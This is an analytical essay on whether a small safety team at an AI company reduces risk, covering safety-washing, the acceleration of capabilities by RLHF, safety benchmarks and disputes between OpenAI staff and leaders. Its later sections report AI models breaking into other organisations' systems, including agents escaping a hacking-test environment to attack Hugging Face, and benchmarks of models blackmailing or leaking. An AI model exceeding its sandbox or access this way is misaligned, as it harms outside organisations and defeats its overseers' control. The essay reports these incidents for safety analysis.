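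Even a useful safety team could do harm overall by making the company look safer than it is. A team that removed a twentieth of the risk would increase risk on balance if its existence persuaded legislators to drop a law that would have removed half. The objection could therefore hold even at a company whose leaders never overruled the team.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Companies greenwash when they mislead people into thinking their products or practices are good for the environment. According to an encyclopedia entry that Vaintrob quotes, Jay Westerveld coined the word. He applied it to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels, because he concluded that their real aim was often profit.

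*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) describes a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl warns that these claims come from a book hostile to the company, though he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. He also thinks greenwashing often does some good, and the preserve presumably helps the butterflies, but the advertisements can mislead viewers about the rest of the company.

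By 2018, critics of the technology industry were talking about "ethics-washing", a term Wagner (2018) credits to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference that May. Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* argued that companies and governments often treated ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. In one of his examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. If Wagner's account is fair, someone whose job was ethics was defending her employer against an ethical complaint.

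*The contestation of tech ethics* defines ethics-washing as promoting ethics research and discussion to defuse criticism and regulation, without committing to behave ethically. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it.

Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post of the same name. He had in mind a new company that planned to train AI to operate every piece of software with a suitable interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter on the post remembered hearing the word often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may not have been the first to use it. In a 2024 paper also titled *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues applied the word to benchmarks on which greater capability is mistaken for greater safety.

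In a January 2023 post, Vaintrob extended the charge to safety teams. One tactic she lists is to start or expand a safety team and feature it in the media, or in conversations with people who worry about safety, without giving it much power.

AI companies may find this easier than oil companies do. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace staff went to the same parties, and said AI already worked like this. Few of Chevron's critics would consider working there, but many of the people best able to criticize an AI company might take a job at it, and the company could then point to them as evidence of its good intentions.

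### Who might be reassured

Recruits would have to believe that joining the company reduces the danger, or at least doesn't add to it. If they are wrong, capable people who would otherwise have stayed away help build dangerous systems sooner. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed safety jobs at OpenAI. A reply to *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* said some readers would take a listing as at least a partial endorsement of the company's mission. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the complaint that these listings gave no warning about the companies' past conduct, and a guess that half the readers or more might not know about it. The greater harm probably comes from engineers who join other departments, because a misled safety researcher can still do safety research.

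Customers would have to believe they can trust the product with more. A bank might then give an AI access to systems it would otherwise keep closed, which would give a misaligned AI more ways to do damage. The bank's payments would also help fund the next model. But most customers probably care more about everyday reliability than about takeover risk, so ten people studying scheming AIs may hardly affect what they buy.

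How investors would react is less clear. If they believed the team made an expensive accident or a government ban less likely, they might fund the company on better terms, and it could spend the money on compute. They might also see safety staff as a small drag on growth.

To be misled, legislators would have to take the team as evidence that the company can police itself. They might then delay, weaken or abandon a law. This could do more harm than misleading any other audience, because a law would also cover companies that have no safety team.

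The company's own staff can also be reassured too easily. An engineer who would have worried about a launch may assume that the safety team has checked it. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues' social influence can lead people to take AI risk less seriously, and that high pay and rewards for staying can keep them in a job they think they should leave. It considers a complete change of mind unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about risk, but that reason is weaker at a company that isn't concerned. The safety team may also mislead itself, because it sees every safeguard it installs but not how much risk is left.

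### Evidence that reassurance changes behaviour

Vaintrob quotes a magazine article on "humanewashing", in which meat and egg producers use comforting labels to hide how they treat animals. The clearest number comes from a national US survey by C.O.nxt, a food marketing firm. It found that claims about animal welfare or naturalness on packages of meat, dairy and eggs made over half of consumers more inclined to buy the products.

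This is weak evidence about AI, because people who intend to buy something may not buy it, and some of the labels may have been accurate. Choosing eggs is also a much smaller decision than choosing an employer or voting on a law. A legislator has more time than a shopper to investigate, although an AI company's safety is harder to check than the label on a box of eggs.

A related worry is that companies gain credibility by paying researchers. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* calls it "ethics-washing" when commercial interests co-opt ethicists and other researchers who make ethical claims. It argues from examples and does not show how much more the public trusts a company as a result.

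Recent AI laws provide some evidence that voluntary safety measures don't always discourage regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. It adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

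But legislators may also have asked for less than they would have otherwise. Anthropic (2026) says governments have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as several companies were already doing. Without those examples, legislatures might have passed stricter laws or none.

An experiment could measure part of the effect. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to read one of two descriptions of the same AI company, only one of which mentions a ten-person safety team, and then ask what rules the company needs. The answers would show whether mentioning such a small team changes the staff's views, though they wouldn't predict votes.

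A safety team can cause some false reassurance and still do more good than harm. Suppose it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and a law would reduce it by another ten percentage points. The team would do more harm than good only if it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than ten points, for example from 30% to below 20%. One obscure team is unlikely to have that much influence. But if the law would have made five similar companies safer by the same amount, a fall of roughly two points would cancel out the team's benefit.

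### Safety policies as signals

A former OpenAI employee replied to *Ten people on the inside* that many safety policies were useful chiefly as costly signals, and called them "kayfabe", professional wrestling's term for the pretence that staged fights are real. The commenter was apparently Richard Ngo. Others in the discussion had been debating why a "Richard" left OpenAI, and the commenter answered by explaining the decision in the first person. The podcast Manifold describes Ngo as a former member of OpenAI's governance team who resigned. The commenter gave untrustworthy leadership as a significant reason for leaving, and said that bad safety policies were not one.

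A signal is costly if it would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean it. Delaying a launch for a month is a costly signal, but keeping ten employees because firing them would be a nuisance isn't.

Suppose half of all AI companies care about catastrophic risk. All of these companies have a safety team, but so do 80% of the companies that don't care. Hearing that a company has a team should raise an observer's confidence that it cares from 50% to only about 56%. Suppose also that 60% of the companies that care would delay a launch by a month for safety, compared with 10% of the others. Seeing such a delay should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 86%.

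An observer who hears only about the team and becomes 86% confident has treated a signal that is easy to fake as one that is hard to fake. Safety staff can unintentionally encourage this mistake if they persuade the company to adopt a policy mainly as a symbol of commitment, because people outside may take it for a working safeguard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy looked like a costly signal. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that promise.

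The company argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments or other companies, and that tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

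The promise had always been weaker than it appeared. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

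This part of the episode looks most like safety-washing. Anyone who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because of the pledge was more confident than its wording justified. But leaving a flattering misunderstanding uncorrected doesn't show that a company meant to create it.

The revision also had points in its favour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thought its models were and why it had gone ahead with them. It also began to publish safety goals, which it called public targets and not hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive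 safeguards or a pause. They still worried that Anthropic largely judged its own progress, as it had before, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new position. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

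None of this shows that Anthropic's safety staff caused the false confidence. People relied on a document the company had published, and its leaders could have made the same promise without employing any safety researchers.

### The White House accord

An internal safety team has recently become part of what AI companies offer the public. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

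- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump, who had pushed back on calls for new safety rules, called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Wanting that confidence is not misleading if the controls justify it.

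An unconcerned developer could probably satisfy the accord with little effort. It could name its ten safety staff as the internal team and look for a lenient auditor, since the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can also attend the ceremony without promising anything. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive was one of several guests who didn't sign.

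The ten might benefit too. They could cite their employer's signature when asking for access to a risky project, and the board committee might side with them against an executive. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

It is too early to say whether the accord has made legislation less likely. Trump opposed new rules before anyone signed, so they might have stalled anyway. To show that a signatory's safety staff had reassured anybody, someone would need evidence that legislators or the public would have demanded more if the company had signed the same accord without a safety team. Proof that the company wanted only good publicity wouldn't show this.

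### How a safety team can make its company look worse

A safety team does little to make a company look safer if the company barely mentions it, and the company in Shlegeris's scenario may have no interest in publicizing its team of ten. Chevron's preserve would have reassured very few people without the advertisements. However, the company could start talking about its safety team just after an accident or just before a legislative hearing, when reassurance would be most valuable, and the team would have little control over that.

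Public promises also give critics a standard to cite. Journalists could compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 statements because the company had published both. Williams and Freund think the old pledge meant Anthropic's reputation would suffer more if it released a model without adequate safeguards.

This works only if people can read the standard. The Trump administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In a coalition letter on 9 September, ARI (2026) asked the president to release the framework. While it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken it.

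Safety findings can embarrass the company that publishes them. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the accord's clause about models hacking other systems followed these disclosures. If the disclosures influenced the wording, the people who found and reported the problems helped raise the public's expectations of AI companies.

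An unconcerned developer may not allow such reports. It could publish the team's reassuring results and keep the alarming ones private. This would give a false overall picture even if every published sentence was accurate. Safety staff who can't publish freely therefore have more reason to worry about this objection than those who can.

### Telling safety-washing from weak effort

Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. Someone replying to Vaintrob pointed out that people can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. A company whose safety work achieves little may be insincere, or it may be trying and failing.

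Wagner suggested six minimum criteria for taking a company's ethical commitments seriously, including independent external oversight, openness about the reasons for its decisions, and a clear account of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. The accord partly meets the oversight criterion by calling for outside auditors. Anthropic's Risk Reports do better on openness, although the company requires external review of them only in certain circumstances. The criteria help to identify strong commitments but are less useful for judging sincerity, because a well-meaning small company might fail several of them for lack of staff.

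A better sign of a company's sincerity is what it tells people when it overrules its safety team. Leaders under commercial pressure will sometimes overrule the team whether or not they are sincere about safety, but only those using the team for show have a strong reason to hide it.

| Situation | Weak but sincere effort | Safety-washing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders launch a model against the team's advice | The company admits it and gives its reasons | The company praises the team and leaves out the advice |
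| The team finds something that could hurt sales | The company publishes it, perhaps late | The company publishes only the flattering results |
| The public thinks a promise is firmer than it is | The company corrects the mistake | The company benefits from it and stays silent |
| The budget shrinks | Publicity about safety shrinks along with the work | The work shrinks and the publicity doesn't |

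Anthropic's record on its pause pledge is mixed by this test. It left people thinking for more than two years that the promise was firmer than it was, but it then announced the change itself and explained why.

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of what the team recommended before a launch, compared with what the company later told the public. The board committees in the White House accord are supposed to receive reports from internal teams, so such records may soon exist at several companies, though outsiders would still need permission to read them. Until then, the ten could at least refuse to appear in the company's publicity unless they were free to say what they had asked for and not received.

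## The objection that safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities

The ten safety staff could do harm even if nobody outside the company had heard of them. They could help the company build powerful AI sooner, which would leave everyone less time to learn how to make such systems safe.

Safety work could speed up dangerous capabilities in three ways. The most direct is by making the product better. Customers and people who worry about misalignment both want an AI that does what it is asked. If a safety technique makes a model follow instructions more reliably, the company can sell more of it and spend the money on training a more capable one.

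Safeguards can also let a company use a model that it would otherwise hold back. One of the eleven experts who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it encourages companies to deploy models that had been too risky. The expert raised this as a possibility and did not say that any particular company had done it.

Whether safety work speeds up a release at an unconcerned developer depends on what would have delayed it. The leaders wouldn't hold a model back over takeover risk, so a safeguard against takeover would barely change their plans. But they might well delay a model that leaked customers' data, because leaks are expensive, and a safety team that fixed the leaks would bring the launch forward. Safety work can also speed up development when the company uses AI internally. If a monitor catches most of AI agents' mistakes,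 managers may let the agents run more experiments unsupervised, and the next model will arrive sooner.

The third way safety work can speed up capabilities is by supplying staff. A company can move safety staff to product work, or attract engineers with a safety job and later offer them a different one. 80,000 Hours thinks the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest a shortage of talent, so each skilled recruit probably increases the total work these companies do. One of its anonymous experts described how people can stay in a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted, and never get around to the most important safety work.

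### Training with human feedback

The main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped develop and companies now use to make chatbots helpful. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but that doesn't make it good at answering questions. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them.

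Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its language model from 2020, into a group of models called InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
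3. The first model practised on new requests while an algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model is trained to predict which responses people prefer, so it can score thousands of a language model's responses without anyone having to rate them.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

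Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers' uses. A safety researcher could welcome this, because it gives a company a commercial reason to adopt an alignment technique. It also gives the objection much of its force, because a small safety project had improved the product more than a hundredfold increase in model size had.

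But the contractors were judging how good the answers were, not how much the models knew, and a model that knows less can still give better answers. One of the anonymous experts similarly said that aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world. Many people expect that understanding to be what makes misaligned AI dangerous.

The technique also made the models safer in some ways. When they had to answer from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). They also produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful. But they followed harmful instructions too, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

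### Christiano and his critics

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended his decision to do that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

He had wanted to study the harder problem of how people could supervise an AI whose work they couldn't fully check. All the proposed solutions relied on training a model with expensive human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that was impractical. He argued that safety researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study how it failed, and that they would learn more from a real system than from speculation.

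Christiano didn't think RLHF had accelerated AI very much, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable commercially. In a footnote he added much later, he made what he called wild guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

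He also argued that avoiding RLHF could backfire. If AI seemed less useful than it was, people would underestimate it for longer and then invest in a rush when they noticed their mistake. One reader replied that it would be better to go slowly at first and then decide not to rush later.

The most persistent critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment.

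A defender of the research answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. People would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. The defender could accept that, and guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution, so the two sides' estimates were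 closer than their tone suggested.

Another commenter put the replaceability argument as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers had achieved nothing by developing it, and if they wouldn't have, the research had done harm. The reply was that doing the work sooner still matters, because its benefits arrive earlier. But the commercial effects of RLHF also came earlier, so its value depends partly on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

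The defender of RLHF made the large concession that safety researchers could have worked on something else until other people developed it. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well on models as small as GPT-3, and needed models about a hundred times larger than the defender had expected.

### What has happened since

Within days of Christiano's post, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any consumer application before it. In response, the critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

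The critic then argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed what a company got from the best alternative to RLHF, and that it behaved too badly to be worth selling. This argument relied on someone else's guesses about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

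Comparing two of OpenAI's own models is a slightly better test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Some people who had used both kinds of model found the newer kind much better at conversation, while others saw only a modest improvement. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so any improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

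One contributor to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested an explanation that fits both impressions. RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and companies may base release decisions mainly on the bad ones. If that is right, RLHF also accelerated AI by making a chatbot safe enough to launch.

The history of RLHF also includes the third route. Some members of Christiano's team began putting its results into OpenAI's products, and this effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Before that, the group had built much of the machinery for training language models. The defender of RLHF thought the best argument that the research had done harm was about these safety-minded people helping to train language models, not about the technique itself.

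By August 2024, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that RLHF had "arguably sped up the field in general". It still guessed that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but said it was very controversial which research does. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF, so more data on ChatGPT's popularity wouldn't settle the question.

### What safety benchmarks measure

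The RLHF dispute is about one technique. Ren and colleagues looked for a more general way to tell safety progress from capabilities progress, using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

They gathered the scores of 26 chatbot models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated a single capabilities score for each model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

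| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognizing what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
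| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities. They found that people couldn't reliably guess which ones would. Small changes in measurement also mattered. For example, two ways of scoring whether a model knows how likely it is to be right had correlations with capabilities of 95.5% and 20.1%.

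A high correlation means that a company can usually raise its safety score by training a bigger model, but it does not show that safety research makes models more capable. The study therefore supports the objection only indirectly. A safety team judged by one of these benchmarks can succeed by doing capabilities research, and may not notice. Ren and colleagues thought this had happened to research on supervising advanced AI, where many methods amounted to new ways of getting better answers to maths and science questions.

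A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models at random would probably have a low correlation too. A high correlation also doesn't make the tested property unimportant, since a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for some purposes. But the problem will probably shrink as models grow, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth won't solve.

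The strongly negative correlations are a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

Later work suggests that capability and safety are distinct but not simply opposed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf. Models that knew more were better at retail customer service (a correlation of 60% on the same scale) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). In an expanded comparison of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −16%, though the change could be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge could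 differ considerably in safety depending on which company had made them.

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and described their analysis as exploratory. There seemed to be a clear trade-off between two kinds of safety when they compared seven models (−64%), but it vanished with 18 (2%). On one benchmark's main score, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models. A safety team that trusted such a score could make its model look better without making it safer or more capable.

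Ren and colleagues left out areas without established benchmarks. Their results therefore have little bearing on much of the work Shlegeris wants his ten people to do, such as monitoring an AI that may be hiding its aims.

### How much a few people can accelerate

Christiano thinks safety researchers should expect to contribute only a small part of AI progress. There are few of them, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and each extra person adds less when many others already work on the same problems. If ten people among a thousand researchers contributed as much as their average colleague, they would speed up the company's research by about 1%, or less than four days a year, and people working on safeguards should contribute less than that.

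However, a single project can differ greatly from the average. RLHF also came from a small group, and if the critic's estimate is right, its effect was much larger than the group's size would suggest. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation.

The argument that someone else would take the job anyway is a weaker defence. 80,000 Hours points out that the company probably chose the candidate who would do the job best, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

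A few weeks of acceleration matter more if safety research can't be rushed. One of the anonymous experts imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI and ten years with it, in a world that would survive for only five years after AGI arrived. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, but the other half would take ten years without AGI, so they would have to start at least ten years before it arrived.

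### A rule of thumb and two stricter views

80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work if "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. It considers this rule reasonable until people know how to build such AI safely, but not always decisive. The rule would exclude most jobs at leading AI companies, including many in marketing and fundraising. It can allow a safety job that speeds up AI a little, if the job mainly reduces risk.

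The rule also separates different kinds of technical work. 80,000 Hours thinks training larger models on more data contributes most to acceleration. Adjusting a model after its main training, as RLHF does, contributes less directly, although a better product attracts investment that can pay for larger models.

People who think it is never acceptable to speed up AI without a plan to make it safe would find this too lenient. One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection compared AI companies to businesses that pull an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of profit. The contributor objected most to publishing advances in capabilities and to making AI look exciting and profitable, but still accepted people taking AI jobs at companies that kept their research private and stayed away from the frontier.

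A second strict expert allowed an exception for alignment research that can't avoid advancing capabilities. The researchers would have to keep the research private, recognize when a system was unsafe, and be able to refrain from deploying it. The ten could perhaps meet the first two conditions but not the third, because their leaders decide what the company deploys. The exception therefore wouldn't cover them.

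Another expert thought the label "capabilities" was little help in judging whether a project was good or bad. They found it more useful to ask whether the work removed an obstacle to AGI, encouraged others to spend more, made new alignment research possible, or increased the risk of misalignment, and who would learn about it. By that standard, publishing ways to train large models more efficiently is among the most worrying kinds of work. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with a known range of views and 11 replied, so the number on each side doesn't show what most experts think.

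### Which safety work is most exposed

At an unconcerned developer, the main kinds of safety work fall roughly in this order, from least to most exposed to this objection. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured how much each kind speeds up dangerous capabilities.

| Work | How it could speed up AI | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Hardly at all, and it stops rivals from catching up by stealing | Very low |
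| Gathering evidence of risk | A striking demonstration may excite investors or show others what to build | Low |
| Reviewing the AI's activity after the fact | Managers may give the AI more freedom if they trust the review | Low to moderate |
| Blocking jailbreaks and harmful answers | The company can launch sooner and sell to more cautious customers | Moderate |
| Developing better ways to supervise advanced AI | The same methods can make models better at maths and science | High |
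| Training models to follow instructions and please users | The product improves directly | Very high |

Safety work that is highly exposed to this objection doesn't always speed up capabilities much. For example, product teams will train models to please users anyway, because doing so is now obviously profitable. A safety researcher who joined them would probably change little, for better or worse, and would waste one of the company's ten safety jobs.

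The cases in the middle of the table are harder for the team. The safeguards that the company will most readily accept also help the business, so they are the most likely to bring a launch forward. Before building a monitor, the team could ask what the company would let its AI do once the monitor was running. If the AI already has access to everything, the monitor can reduce risk without greatly expanding what the AI is allowed to do. If managers are waiting for the monitor before they let the AI run experiments by itself, building it could speed up capabilities work considerably.

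Secrecy would only partly help. If the ten kept a useful technique inside the company, competitors couldn't copy it, but neither could safety researchers elsewhere, and the company could still use it to build its next model faster.

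## What happened when safety staff and company leaders disagreed

Most public evidence about disputes between safety staff and AI company leaders concerns OpenAI. Its leaders say they worry about catastrophic risk, so a developer without that worry would probably also have refused any safety staff requests that they refused.

Leaders who reject a safeguard that would take a lot of money or time may still care about safety, but that is harder to believe if they reject one that would take little of either.

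### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

A fuller version of OpenAI's compute pledge promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, with the Superalignment team as the company's main bet and other teams contributing. Many people took the pledge to mean that the Superalignment team would get the compute. When US senators asked in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the whole company.

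| Who gets the compute | Basis for this reading | Work that would count |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | The short announcement, as many people understood it | The team's own experiments |
| Anyone at OpenAI working on superintelligence alignment | The fuller version of the pledge | Other teams' research on controlling much smarter AI as well |
| Safety efforts across the company | The 2024 reply to the senators | Perhaps even stopping today's chatbots from giving harmful answers |

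The widest reading is the easiest to satisfy, because any company that sells a chatbot will spend some compute on stopping harmful answers.

The pledge also set no schedule within its four years, so OpenAI could provide no compute for three years and still keep its word by providing all of it in the fourth. Nobody could prove before July 2027 that the company had broken the literal promise. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left, so compute provided in the fourth year would come too late for the team to use.

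Critics say the team never received the promised share, or even a plan for when it would. OpenAI told the senators that it was still upholding the commitment. A record of how much compute each team requested and received would settle most of this dispute.

The Superalignment team seemed to be in a much stronger position than Shlegeris's ten would be. A co-founder led it, the company had announced it publicly, and it expected far more compute than the ten could hope for. It still lasted only ten months. But the ten would be asking for much less, and a company may be more willing to give up 0.3% of its chips than 20%.

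A pledge would be more useful to a safety team if it named the team, the number of chips and the delivery date. Staff could then complain about a missed delivery without first arguing about what the promise meant.

### Years of warnings about security

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took their concerns to top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which relies on five people familiar with the matter. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

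They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects they didn't work on. Its size and complexity may have deterred human spies, but an AI agent can now search that much material.

Tighter controls would have slowed people down. An engineer who needs permission to read a colleague's code might wait a day for something that used to take a minute.

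OpenAI told reporters that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that its shared store doesn't contain the model weights. According to one person familiar with the matter, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into another company's systems the month before.

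Better security is among the easiest safety requests for a company to grant, because leaders who don't believe in misalignment still want to keep their secrets from competitors. If the five people are right, security still came second to speed for more than three years. An unconcerned developer might therefore neglect even safeguards that serve its own interests. A small team would then have plenty of useful work to do, but might struggle to get anyone to help with it.

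The account has an obvious weakness. Employees who thought OpenAI's security was good enough had much less reason to talk to a reporter.

### Monitoring before the Hugging Face breach

Two employees complained more narrowly that OpenAI wasn't watching its latest models closely enough during tests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them*, which summarizes an account in The New York Times. By their account, they were told that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and OpenAI added no security measures.

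In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them with the test. Hundreds of AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

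The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges more than the two employees did. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had first said publicly that its security team discovered the activity internally.

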